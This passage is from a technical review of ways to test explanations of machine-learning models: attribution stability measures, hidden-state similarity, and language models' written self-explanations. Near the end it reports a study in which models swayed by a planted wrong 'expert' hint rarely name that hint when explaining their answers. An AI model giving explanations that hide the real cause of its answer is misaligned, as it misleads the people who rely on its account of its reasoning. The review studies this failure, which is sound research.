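Agarwal and colleagues tested the measures on three tabular datasets: 1,000 clients of a German bank, 18,876 defendants from the COMPAS dataset, and 48,842 people whose income a model predicts. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression and a neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units. They sampled 100 test points and made 50 altered copies of each. They used seven explanation methods: the plain gradient, input times gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME, SHAP and a random control.

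On the income data, the theoretical bounds were on average 233% above the measured values, or about 3.3 times as high. No measured value exceeded its bound, so the inverted fraction either wasn't used in the calculation or didn't invalidate these bounds.

SmoothGrad was the most stable method by both the representation and output measures, ahead of the others by 12.7% on average. For logistic regression, the "hidden state" was the linear output just before softmax, so the two measures differ only in scaling. Only the small network therefore provides a separate test of the representation measure.

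SmoothGrad's lead is also partly built in. It adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages their gradients. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that its Lipschitz constant is at most

g / (2σ)

where g is the model's largest gradient and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Doubling the noise halves the limit, and with enough noise nearly all inputs get the same explanation. Agarwal and colleagues used the same noise setting, 0.05, for SmoothGrad and for altering continuous features, so SmoothGrad had already averaged over changes much like those in the test.

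*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) proves that an explanation much more sensitive than the model must be unfaithful at some nearby input. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the 2019 paper also shows that smoothing can make an explanation more stable without making it worse at predicting how the output responds to changes.

In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) found that SmoothGrad was the second most stable method on image classifiers but the least faithful. They measured faithfulness by removing sets of pixels and correlating the change in output with the pixels' total attribution.

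Kiourti and colleagues also require the altered copies to have nearly the same output score as the original, not just the same label. Their measure ranked explanation methods in the same order whether the classifier was well or badly trained, while the ranking under an older measure changed. But they average the raw distances between explanations, so this stability may come partly from some methods always producing larger scores than others.

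### What happens to a constant explanation

A method that gives every input the same non-zero attributions explains nothing, but it gets a ratio of 0, the best possible score, because its explanations never change. Rank correlation treats this method differently, as the example of three altered copies of one input shows. The last three columns give each copy's explanation distance from the original under three imaginary methods.

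| | Hidden-state distance | Proportional method | Constant method | Reversed method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Copy 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Copy 3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Largest ratio | | 2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Spearman's ρ | | 1 | undefined | −1 |

The constant method scores best on the largest ratio and the proportional method scores worst, although only the proportional method's explanations track the model's processing. On rank correlation, the proportional method gets a perfect score, the reversed method gets the worst possible score, and the constant method gets no score because its distances are all equal. The second requirement from Atanasova and colleagues is that different processing should produce different explanations, but the ratio never penalises a method for failing to meet it.

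Using percentages doesn't solve this. If a method added 10 to every attribution, a change from 0.2 to 0.4 would become a change from 10.2 to 10.4. The ranking of the features would stay the same, but the percentage change would fall from 100% to about 2%.

The largest ratio is better than ρ at catching rare failures. Suppose a fourth copy has a hidden-state distance of 0.001 and, under the proportional method, an explanation distance of 0.05. The largest ratio jumps from 2 to 50, but ρ stays at 1 because the fourth copy is still the closest by both distances. The jump matters to someone who has to rely on that one explanation. Computing both ρ and the largest ratio over the 50 altered copies of each input would keep the test local without rewarding constant explanations.

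Measures that average the change in an explanation, instead of taking the worst case, also give a constant explanation a perfect score. In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) define reliability as 1 / (1 + Δ), where Δ is the average change in the explanation under small, ordinary disturbances. A constant explanation has a Δ of 0 and scores 1. Among the most reliable methods in their benchmark was mutual information, which measures how strongly a feature and the output are related across a dataset. As they acknowledge, it doesn't explain individual predictions, so it stays the same when one input changes a little.

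### Changes to text

Words can't be changed by tiny numerical amounts, so tests on text replace whole words. Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, used sentence templates with interchangeable nouns. One pair was "The nun bought the son a gift because" and "The woman bought the boy a gift because", both followed by "she". They assumed that a model predicts the pronoun's gender in the same way in both sentences, and computed Pearson's correlation between the two sets of word scores.

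The table shows the average correlations for sentences where the model predicted a female pronoun. The QRNN is a faster relative of the LSTM.

| Explanation method | LSTM | QRNN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.447 | 0.566 | 0.545 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.560 | 0.184 | 0.775 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.735 | 0.499 | 0.542 |

SmoothGrad was the most consistent method for the transformer and by far the least consistent for the QRNN, so its stability on tabular data doesn't carry over to every model. Ding and Koehn also checked plausibility, by testing whether the noun of the predicted gender scored higher than the other noun. With the QRNN, SmoothGrad passed on 79% of these gender sentences and the plain gradient on only 24%, even though the plain gradient was more consistent.

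A method that always highlighted the first word would get a correlation of 1 here. The assumption that the model handles both sentences alike is also untested. "Nun" is much rarer than "woman", and the model might well process it differently.

Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, automated the search for similar texts. Their algorithm starts with the word that the explanation ranks highest and tries synonyms for it, keeping the one that changes the ranking of the words most. It then moves on to the next word, and stops when it reaches a limit on the number of swaps or when the model's output score has changed too much. Stability is Spearman's ρ between the original and the final word rankings. (This ρ compares words within two texts, whereas dataset consistency ranks pairs of texts.)

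They proposed a second test, sensitivity, which adds noise to the embeddings of the words an explanation ranks highest. The less noise it takes to change the prediction, the better the explanation. For BERT, the table compares stability with sensitivity and with the drop in the model's score after removing the top-ranked words. The last three columns are for film reviews.

| Explanation method | Stability, news | Stability, film reviews | Sensitivity (lower is better) | Drop after removal (higher is better) |
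|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.392 | −0.343 | 0.853 | 0.202 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.843 | 0.850 | 0.546 | 0.371 |
| Input times gradient | 0.390 | 0.336 | 0.814 | 0.257 |
| Occlusion | 0.609 | 0.604 | 0.655 | 0.498 |
| LIME | 0.115 | 0.458 | 0.626 | 0.562 |
| VaPGD | 0.869 | 0.853 | 0.542 | 0.373 |

The paper also proposes VaPGD, which takes several small steps in the direction that lowers the model's score fastest and measures how far each word's embedding moves. VaPGD scores best on stability and sensitivity, but it has an advantage on sensitivity because that test uses the same kind of search to find its noise. The plain gradient scores almost as well on both.

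LIME is the best method in the removal test and one of the least stable. Its random sampling probably lowers its stability, since the search keeps whichever swap changes the ranking most, including changes due to chance. This selection also explains why random scores are well below 0. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the model could also cause low stability.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extended such tests to larger models in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*. They explained predictions by occlusion and counted how often the top-ranked word changed after edits such as typos, deleted words and synonyms. When the predicted label stayed the same, the top word changed in 47.1% of cases for BERT and in 7.5% for Llama 70B, which has about 600 times as many parameters.

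They caution that the comparison mixes size with architecture, and that an explanation can be "stably misleading". Ties could be another cause. If a large model assigns such high probability to its prediction that removing any one word makes no measurable difference, all the words tie. A fixed rule such as choosing the leftmost word then gives the same answer before and after most edits, so the explanation is nearly constant.

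The results for the smaller models also look odd. RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, kept the same label after almost every edit on all three datasets, even though some edits deleted a fifth of the words. A classifier that gave every text the same label would produce this result, and its explanations would have little to do with the task.

### Adding features to the explanation

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, change the explanation and watch the prediction. They keep the quarter of the features with the highest attributions, mask the rest, and run the model on what remains. Then they restore up to r of the masked features at random. The stability rate is the probability that the prediction stays the same:

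τᵣ = P[f(x ⊙ α′) = f(x ⊙ α)]

where x ⊙ α is the input with only the explanation's features visible, and α′ is the explanation with the extra features. An older criterion, hard stability, requires that no such addition change the prediction. Jin and colleagues call their version soft stability because it measures how often the prediction survives. In one of their examples, the patches that LIME selected from a photograph were enough for the label "loggerhead sea turtle", but three more patches changed it to "coral reef".

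Sampling makes the rate easy to estimate for any model. To be within ε of the true rate with probability 1 − δ, it takes

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

random additions. With ε and δ both at 0.1, that is 150 runs of the model per explanation, whatever the number of features.

On 2,000 photographs, LIME and SHAP had the highest stability rates, followed by the gradient-based methods, and all of them beat random selection. On tweets classified by RoBERTa, the methods were hard to tell apart, so the test is of limited use for choosing among them on text.

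A constant explanation doesn't automatically pass this test, because the result depends on how the model responds to the visible features. But the formula compares the two masked inputs with each other, not with the full input. Suppose an explanation selects only filler words, and the model labels them "neutral" although it labelled the whole tweet "angry". If adding a few more words leaves the label at "neutral", the explanation counts as stable even though it doesn't account for the original label.

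### Running the method again on the same input

None of these tests separates the effect of changing the input from the randomness of the explanation method itself. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) run the method 50 times on the same input, which gives each feature a distribution of scores. The distance between two distributions is 0 if they coincide and 1 if they don't overlap. An explanation is k-stable if the distributions for its top k features are all at least 0.9 apart from one another, so that the order of those features can be trusted.

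If the scores follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, a distance of 0.9 requires the two averages to be about 2.7 standard deviations apart. Two features with nearly equal importance will fail this test even if the method is faithful.

Conti and colleagues compared LIME, SHAP, random scores and DiCE, which bases its scores on how an input would have to change to get a different label. They tested 50 inputs from each of four tabular datasets. With a random forest as the model, SHAP's k was at least as high as LIME's for every input on two of the datasets, and for 74% and 96% of the inputs on the other two. On the first two datasets, SHAP gave practically the same scores on every run.

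As they point out, a method that always returned the same arbitrary but distinct scores would be perfectly k-stable. Gradient methods without random sampling would also pass automatically. The test is more useful when run before the others. If LIME's scores vary by 0.02 between runs on an unchanged input, a change of 0.02 after a synonym swap is no evidence that either the model or the explanation responded to the new word.

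## Whether hidden-state distance measures a difference in reasoning

Dataset consistency and relative representation stability are both measures that use hidden states to evaluate explanations. This works only if inputs with close hidden states also go through similar computations. Agarwal and colleagues support that premise only by citing an earlier paper on graph data that three of them co-wrote. The premise is true for identical hidden states, but it can fail badly for states that are close but not identical.

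### What identical hidden states guarantee

Each layer of a transformer receives only the hidden states from the layer before it. If two texts have identical hidden states at every token position in layer 6 of BERT, layers 7 to 12 do the same computation for both and return the same prediction. A match at one position isn't enough, because attention in layer 7 can bring in information from all the other positions.

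The first six layers may still have worked differently on the two inputs. A classifier could compute the same "strongly negative" signal from the word "dull" in one review and from a rating of 2 out of 10 in another. Comparing every layer would reveal this, but no two different texts would match at every layer, because their embeddings already differ. A practical test therefore has to accept hidden states that are close rather than identical.

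The logits produced from two hidden states can differ by at most the distance between those states times the Lipschitz constant of the remaining layers. But if that constant is 1,000, the bound still allows hidden states 0.01 apart to produce logits that are 10 apart. Hidden-state distance also doesn't set a minimum difference between the logits, so hidden states that are far apart can lead to the same output.

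*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes a stronger case for comparing representations. It defines similarity by the task of reconstructing the input, and proves that two representations similar for that task are also similar for every task whose answer follows from the input, such as labelling sentiment. The reverse doesn't hold, because two models can agree on the label while discarding different irrelevant details. However, the guarantee concerns information that could be extracted from the hidden states, which the average difference between two vectors doesn't measure. A model also may not use all of that information.

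### Directions that the model ignores

Suppose the last hidden state has three numbers, and the model computes its output by multiplying them by the weights (1, −1, 0) and adding the results. The hidden states (1, 0, 10) and (1, 0, 50) are 40 apart, but the model computes an output of 1 in the same way for both, because it multiplies the third number by 0. If the weights were (100, −1, 0), raising the first number from 0 to 0.05 would raise the output by 5, which is enough to move a probability from 50% to 99.3%.

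A consistency test would treat the first pair as processed very differently and the second as processed almost identically, so it would lower the score of a method that correctly gave both inputs in the first pair the same explanation.

Braun and colleagues describe a general way to change a network's hidden states without ever changing its output, which is to add hidden units with arbitrary incoming weights and zero outgoing weights. They also altered a network that recognises handwritten digits so that its hidden states for 1,024 training images, displayed together, formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted labels for the training images stayed the same.

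Nobody trains networks to do this, and the same network's hidden states did reflect the digits before the alteration. But distances can also change simply because individual units are scaled differently. Suppose two ReLU units have the values (0, 0) for text A, (1, 0.3) for text B and (3, 0.1) for text C. If we multiply the second unit's incoming weights and bias by 100 and divide its outgoing weights by 100, the changes cancel. The network computes the same function as before, and gradients, occlusion and Shapley values give the same attributions.

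| Pair | Hidden-state distance before | Hidden-state distance after | Explanation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 0.65 | 15.5 | 0.1 |
| BC | 1.10 | 11.0 | 0.2 |
| AC | 1.55 | 6.5 | 0.3 |

Spearman's ρ falls from 1 to −1, although neither the function nor the explanations have changed. Dividing each unit's values by their standard deviation across the dataset would prevent this, but it would also give a unit that the model ignores as much influence as any other. (The exact cancellation needs ReLU, so it doesn't apply to the GELU units in BERT.)

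Ordinary training also makes some features much more prominent in hidden states than others. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a small network that learned to classify inputs by two separate features, an easy one that was a linear function of the input and a hard one that was highly non-linear. The network learned both perfectly, but in the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for only about 5%. The easy feature therefore separates the average hidden states about three times as far as the hard one does (√10), although the network makes the same kind of decision about both.

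This imbalance can mislead a comparison of whole networks. In representational similarity analysis, the network trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy feature and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Lampinen and colleagues attribute the imbalance partly to learning order, since training on the hard feature first reduced it. They report similar biases in transformers and convolutional networks.

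A model that judges whether one sentence follows from another might use both word overlap, which is easy, and word order, which is hard. Two examples that differ only in word order could then have close hidden states even if the model treats them differently. An explanation method that detected this difference would get a lower ρ as a result.

### Whether similarity scores track behaviour

The best evidence that hidden-state distance measures a difference in reasoning comes from comparing whole models. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, took sets of networks or layers and used the most accurate member of each set as a reference. For every other member, they measured how far its hidden states were from the reference's and how much its accuracy on a test differed from the reference's. They then computed the rank correlation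 between the hidden-state distances and the accuracy differences.

The comparison covered three main measures of distance. Orthogonal Procrustes rotates one set of hidden states to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the similarities between inputs in one set with those in the other, much like representational similarity analysis. PWCCA finds pairs of directions, one from each set, along which the hidden states are most strongly correlated.

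The table gives Spearman's ρ for BERT models. A probe is a simple classifier trained on the hidden states to test what information they contain.

| What varied | Behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | Sentiment probe | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Pretraining seed and deleted directions | Sentiment probe | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | HANS | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
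| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Test with antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Test with numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

The third row, which matters most here, uses the 100 copies of BERT from McCoy and colleagues, which differ mainly on the HANS examples. Ding and colleagues computed hidden states only on ordinary sentence pairs, yet the distances still partly predicted accuracy on HANS. So hidden states can reveal a difference in how models work that hardly shows in their labels for those pairs.

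But the last two rows show almost no relationship. Ding and colleagues suggest this may be because the models' accuracies varied less on these tests than on HANS, or because combining two sources of randomness made the differences harder to detect. Even a good measure should score below 1, because each test covers only one kind of behaviour.

They also deleted directions from the last layer of BERT, starting with those along which the hidden states vary least. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the distance between two networks trained from different seeds. With CKA, the change became detectable only after they had deleted 97% of the directions, when a sentiment probe's accuracy had already fallen from 80% to 63% (guessing gives 50%). With Procrustes it became detectable at about 85%, and with PWCCA at about 55%. But PWCCA seemed too sensitive to differences between networks,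 because it put layer 7 of one network further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer in its own network.

CKA missed the loss because the directions with the largest variance dominate its score. The average absolute difference that Atanasova and colleagues use also gives more influence to units that vary a lot, so it could miss small but important differences.

CKA scores are also easy to manipulate. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes an experiment in which researchers altered several layers to reach CKA scores they had chosen in advance, while hardly changing the models' behaviour. According to the survey, few studies have examined how similarity in representations relates to similarity in behaviour.

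A later study, *What if I ask in alia lingua?* (2025), found a positive relationship within a single model. It measured how similarly each of two Qwen3 language models behaves across languages on multiple-choice questions. Pairs of languages with more similar behaviour also tended to have more similar hidden states for translations of the same sentence. The hidden-state measure subtracted the similarity between sentences that weren't translations of each other, so the result doesn't just reflect a general resemblance between all hidden states. The study compared hidden states at only some layers and doesn't establish that similar hidden states cause similar answers.

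### The choice of measure, layer and moment

Hidden states can be very similar even for unrelated words. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured the cosine similarity between the hidden states of randomly chosen words. The average would be 0 if hidden states pointed equally in all directions, but in GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. BERT's hidden states also lie in a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy.

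A cosine similarity of 0.95 between two hidden states means little by itself. If the hidden states of random words in the same layer have an average similarity of 0.99, the two states are less alike than those of two random words are on average. Ethayarajh corrects for this by subtracting each layer's random-word average.

Subtracting one number from every similarity doesn't change their order, so this correction doesn't affect ρ within a layer. Subtracting the average hidden state from each vector before computing the cosines can change the order. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but subtracting their average, (10, 0), from each lowers it to −1. A shared component doesn't affect the average absolute difference between two vectors because it cancels out.

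It doesn't remove irrelevant directions along which words vary. *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)* (2021) finds that the two directions of greatest variation in BERT's word vectors strongly reflect how common a word is. If "exasperating" is rarer than "tedious", the hidden states for the two film reviews might be far apart partly for that reason, even if the classifier treats the words as synonyms.

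Distances also depend on the layer. Ethayarajh found that a word's hidden states in different sentences become less similar in higher layers, so early layers mostly reflect the word itself and later ones reflect more of the context. Ding and colleagues left out layers 1 to 7 of pretrained BERT in their deletion experiment because probes on them performed close to chance. An average over all 12 layers may therefore include many from which a simple classifier can extract little information about sentiment.

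*On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* warns that the choice of layer and how a text is split into tokens can both materially change which items look similar. Reporting ρ for all 12 layers would show the effect of layer choice. The highest of 12 noisy values is usually too high, so reporting it alone would exaggerate the result.

When a model writes out long working before it answers, researchers must also choose the point in that working at which to compare hidden states. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) studied QwQ-32B on puzzles about stacking blocks. In each version of a puzzle, the researchers replaced the action names with unrelated words, so "pick up" might become "attack". They compared the hidden states for the same action under different names.

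These hidden states became more similar as the model worked, until their similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens. By then, the actions clustered by their role in the puzzle in layer 40 but not yet in layer 10. Successful solutions typically took 15,000 to 20,000 tokens. Two versions of a puzzle could therefore look similar or different depending on the layer and how far the model has got.

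QwQ-32B's base model, which was not trained to write long solutions, showed much the same convergence when it processed QwQ's text. Kharlapenko and colleagues conclude that language models in general adapt this way, and that models like QwQ benefit because they produce enough text to make use of it. So two models can develop similar hidden states on the same text even though only one would have written it.

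### What can raise the correlation without faithfulness

Even if distance measured the model's processing perfectly, ρ could be high because another property of the texts, such as length, affects both hidden states and explanations. Length is a likely reason why random scores reached 0.426 in one of the tests by Atanasova and colleagues.

Shared words can also make hidden-state similarity correlate with explanation similarity. Texts with many words in common start from similar embeddings, so their hidden states tend to be similar. An explanation method that looked up each word's score in a fixed sentiment dictionary would give these texts similar explanations too, so it could get a positive ρ without running the model. Texts on the same topic have a weaker version of this problem because they use related words.

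The predicted class can have an even larger effect, because training pushes apart the hidden states of texts with different labels so that the last layer can separate them. Suppose a method gives the same explanation for all positive reviews and another for all negative ones, so that its explanations contain no information beyond the label. If half of the pairs share a label, and their hidden states are always closer than those of the other half, this method gets a ρ of about 0.87, more than twice the highest dataset consistency in the 2020 study.

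Some attribution methods also favour words in certain positions. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (Rahimi, Daliri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2025) reports that position dominated the attributions for the final layer of the models studied. If a method always gives high scores to the last few words, texts of similar length will get similar explanations whatever they contain.

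Two systems can rely on entirely different features and still have nearly the same pattern of distances. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, showed this with networks trained to sort photographs into ten categories. They trained one network on normal photographs and another on photographs that each had one added pixel, whose position revealed the category. They placed the pixels close together for categories that were close together in the first network's hidden states.

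The second network classified photographs perfectly with the pixel and performed near chance without it, so it relied on the pixel. The first network ignored it. Yet on photographs with the pixel, the correlation between the two networks' hidden-state distances was about as high as for two normally trained networks. The correlation was much lower when the researchers placed the pixels without regard to the first network's distances.

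They had chosen the pixel positions to produce this effect, so the result looks contrived. In another experiment, they arranged the pixels by an ordinary hierarchy, with the pixels for animals near one another and those for faces near one another. A network that relied on these pixels matched distances from human brain scans as well as a network trained on natural photographs did.

Explanation similarity could match hidden-state similarity by the same kind of accident. Suppose a classifier relies on the rating at the end of a review, while an explanation method highlights adjectives. Reviews with similar ratings tend to contain similar adjectives, so the correlation ρ could be high even though the method highlights words the classifier does not rely on. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) identifies symmetries among the inputs as another possible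 cause of misleading results.

In the limiting case, the explanation is a copy of the hidden state. Both distances are then the same, so ρ is 1, but a reader can't tell from 184,320 numbers which words in a 20-token review mattered. A shorter explanation can have the same problem. Multiplying the hidden state by a random matrix with 20 rows gives one number per token, and such random projections roughly preserve distances, typically to within about 16%. If the distances in the dataset vary much more than that, ρ stays high even though the scores have no connection to the tokens they are assigned to.

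### Controls for common causes

Atanasova and colleagues included random scores, which are the simplest control. Random scores can reveal the effect of length, but not the effects of shared words or predicted labels, because they do not depend on either. The fixed dictionary and the two fixed explanations described above would be better baselines for those two effects, but none of the consistency studies discussed so far has used them.

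If researchers know which property might be responsible, they can use a partial rank correlation. It removes the part of ρ that a third quantity, such as the difference in length, accounts for:

ρ(H, E | C) = (ρ(H, E) − ρ(H, C) · ρ(E, C)) / √((1 − ρ(H, C)²) · (1 − ρ(E, C)²))

where H is hidden-state distance, E is explanation distance and C is the difference in length. If H and E have a correlation of 0.40, and each has a correlation of 0.60 with C, the result is (0.40 − 0.36) / 0.64, or 0.06. Nearly all of the apparent consistency would be due to length. If the correlations with C were only 0.30, the result would be 0.34.

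Researchers have made similar corrections in other comparisons. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) adjusts CKA for the similarity of the inputs, because similar inputs can make even random, untrained networks look alike. After the adjustment, two random networks had a similarity of 0.43 in their first layer, compared with 0.72 for a pretrained network and a fine-tuned version of it. The trained pair now correctly scores higher, but 0.43 is still high for two networks that have learned nothing. Rahimi and colleagues used attributions to predict brain activity in people listening to stories, and found that the attributions added something to a prediction from the sound and the rate of speech alone.

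Removing all the influence of shared words would also remove some of the real agreement between a faithful explanation and the hidden states, because the model reasons about those words. A comparison with similarity computed from fixed word vectors, which don't depend on context, might be more informative. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) includes such a baseline in its layer-by-layer comparison of hidden states with a language model's word associations.

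Another option is to compare only pairs of texts with the same length and predicted label. Tests that replace one word with a synonym come close to this, since they keep the length, most of the words and usually the label. Matching makes the pairs more alike, which tends to lower ρ even for a good method, so the baselines should use the same pairs.

These controls require researchers to know what to control for. Dujmović and colleagues doubt that statistical corrections are enough for complex inputs, where the responsible feature may be unknown and present throughout the dataset. They recommend testing on more varied data and changing the suspected feature directly. In their experiment, testing the networks on photographs without the pixel was enough to reveal the difference between them.

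### Weighting distances by their effect on the output

The readout example suggests a different kind of correction, which is to give more weight to hidden-state numbers that affect the output more:

D(i, j) = Σ |∂z/∂hₖ| · |hₖ(i) − hₖ(j)|

where ∂z/∂hₖ is the gradient of the output with respect to the k-th hidden-state number. With the weights (1, −1, 0), the distance between (1, 0, 10) and (1, 0, 50) falls from 40 to 0. With the weights (100, −1, 0), the shift of 0.05 counts as 5. The rescaled ReLU unit no longer matters either, because its values are 100 times as large but its gradient is 100 times smaller.

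*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) applies a related idea to networks and monkey brains by comparing only the activity relevant to the decision. In a simulation, it added increasing amounts of shared activity unrelated to the task, which soon overwhelmed representational similarity analysis but hardly affected decision variable correlation.

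The consistency studies discussed so far haven't weighted distances in this way. Doing so would bring back a form of circularity, because the weights are gradients and could favour gradient-based explanations. Gradients can also miss a unit that matters, such as a ReLU unit that is at zero for one text and active for the other.

### Swapping hidden states between inputs

A causal test avoids gradients by copying hidden states from one input into the model's run on another, as He and colleagues did with the outputs of attention heads.

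The test has to swap only part of a layer's hidden states, because swapping all of them would make the later layers return the second text's prediction. Suppose a model's output is its evidence that a review is negative minus its evidence that the review is positive. One review has the values (1, 0) and another has (3, 2), so the output is 1 for both. Copying only the first value from the second review into the first raises the output to 3, and copying only the second value lowers it to −1. The model reached the same output from mild criticism in the first review and from strong criticism with some praise in the second. Adding up the absolute changes gives a distance of 4, and a value that doesn't affect the output would add nothing to it.

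Researchers could correlate this distance with explanation distance in the usual way, but none of the consistency studies discussed so far has. Swapping one head at a time in a model with 144 attention heads would take 576,000 runs for 4,000 pairs of texts, which is feasible if the model is small. Swapping would work best for texts whose words line up, such as those built from a template. A mixture of two texts' hidden states may also be unlike anything the model normally computes, an objection that also applies to masking words.

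The experiments with QwQ-32B show why swaps need controls. Kharlapenko and colleagues averaged the hidden states for each puzzle action over many different names, then replaced the model's own hidden states for the action words with these averages. The model still solved a reasonable share of puzzles, but it also did so when they used the same vector for every action, so success after a swap was weak evidence that the new hidden states had the right meaning. A more useful control was to shuffle the averages, giving each action the average for a random action. The correct averages gave higher accuracy than the shuffled ones.

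Another experiment mixed hidden states from late in successful solutions into the early part of new ones. From layer 20 onwards, this improved accuracy more than mixing in random vectors did. In the first ten layers, random vectors also improved accuracy, perhaps because they disrupted the misleading everyday meanings of words like "attack". Without the random control, the improvement in those layers would have looked like evidence that the hidden states contained useful information about the puzzle.

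## Language models that explain themselves in words

When asked why it gave an answer, a chatbot will write a reason in ordinary sentences, which researchers call a self-explanation. LIME and the gradient methods calculate their scores from the model by a fixed procedure, but the model generates a self-explanation token by token, as it does the answer. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that language models have no access to the process behind their answers, so self-explanations are unlikely to be genuine introspection.

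Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, tested whether models' explanations of their own answers mention a cause that the experimenter had planted. A sentence before each multiple-choice question said that a domain expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. The sentence made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When the models then had to explain their answers, at most 1.8% of the explanations gave the expert as the reason in three of the four models tested, and 6.4% did in the fourth.

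Suppose the model gets two of these questions wrong because of the expert, one about a date and the other about a film. Faithful explanations would be nearly the same, but the ones the model writes are about dates and films and have little in common. Dataset consistency should be able to detect this kind of failure, though it's much harder to compute for sentences than for word scores.

### Asking for a reason can change the answer

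Computing an attribution does not change the model's prediction, but requesting an explanation can, because the request becomes part of the prompt. If the model writes the explanation before the answer, the explanation also becomes part of the input for the answer.

*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on a graduate economics exam. Asking for an explanation raised the probability of a correct answer by 6.2 percentage points. Models explained their answers in 58% of responses without the request and 93% with it. If the request helped only by making models write explanations they would otherwise have left out, it raised the probability of a correct answer in those responses by about 18 points.

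In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) had three models answer survey questions about affordable housing as particular kinds of resident. When the models explained before choosing, 20.6% to 35.3% of their answers differed from those they gave without explaining. Each answer was a separate random sample, so some would have differed even if the models had answered without explaining both times.

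The effect can be much larger. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had the language model Qwen3-8B decide whether an assistant should speak up in a group conversation or stay silent. When the model answered directly, it chose to speak at 98.9% of the moments when the assistant should have been silent. When it reasoned in writing first, the rate fell to 23.2%. The written reasoning can't explain the direct answers at these moments, because it led to a different answer in most cases.

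Eftekharizadeh asked for the answer first and the reason in a later turn, which keeps the request for a reason from affecting the answer. But the answer is then in the model's context when it writes the explanation, so the model may construct a plausible reason from the answer alone.

### Measuring the distance between two reasons

"The applicant earns too little" and "income falls short of requirements" give the same reason but have no words in common, so counting shared words would miss the similarity. The usual alternative is to use a text encoder, a network that turns a whole text into one vector, and compare the vectors of the two texts by cosine similarity.

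*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) compared explanations that the same model wrote with and without being given the correct label, and the similarity scores varied widely by measure. For the model Gemma, the pairs scored 38.1 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, which looks for shared sequences of words, and 89.7 with the text encoder SBERT. BERTScore, which matches tokens by their hidden states, gave 91.1, or 47.5 after rescaling. Rescaling normally sets the score of unrelated sentences to 0, so these two figures imply that unrelated sentences would get about 83 before rescaling. The paper takes the high scores as a sign that the label had little influence on content, but 91.1 is weaker evidence of this if unrelated sentences would score about 83.

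Switching from ROUGE-L to SBERT to measure explanation similarity could change Spearman's ρ, though rescaling the similarity scores wouldn't. *EVADE* (2025) found that language models' explanations differ more in wording than human ones do, but less in meaning. A measure based on shared words, such as ROUGE-L, would therefore exaggerate how much a model's reasons vary.

Text encoders have the opposite weakness, because they respond strongly to topic. *R-DEIM Net* (2026) used a language model to explain whether two questions were paraphrases. The cosine similarity between explanations and questions averaged 0.57 when the explanation was about those questions and 0.07 when the questions were chosen at random. The paper concludes that the explanations are specific to their questions, but an explanation that named the right subject and gave a wrong reason would probably score well too.

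A language model can also judge whether two reasons are the same. *FlowBalance* (2026) does this for mathematical solutions in two steps. The judge first summarises the strategy that each solution attempts, without correcting it, and then groups the anonymised summaries. Under its instructions, solutions that differ only in wording, notation or length share a strategy, but coordinate geometry and synthetic geometry count as different strategies. Grouping produces only two distances, same or different, so most pairs are tied and Kendall's τ_A would be better than ρ.

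People may not agree on the groups either. Mendi and Bent used GPT-5 to sort the model's stated reasons for speaking up into five types, such as correcting a fact or defining a concept. Two people who labelled the same 120 texts agreed with GPT-5 on 55% and 66% of them, but with each other on only 38%. The types are too vague for people to apply reliably, as Mendi and Bent acknowledge, so a more capable judge wouldn't solve the problem.

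### What the rank correlation would need

Measuring dataset consistency for self-explanations would require a hidden state from before the model starts writing the explanation. Later hidden states encode the explanation's words, so the distance between hidden states and the distance between explanations would agree partly because both measure the same text. The same circularity gave attention visualisation a score of 0.9999 in the tests by Mersha and colleagues.

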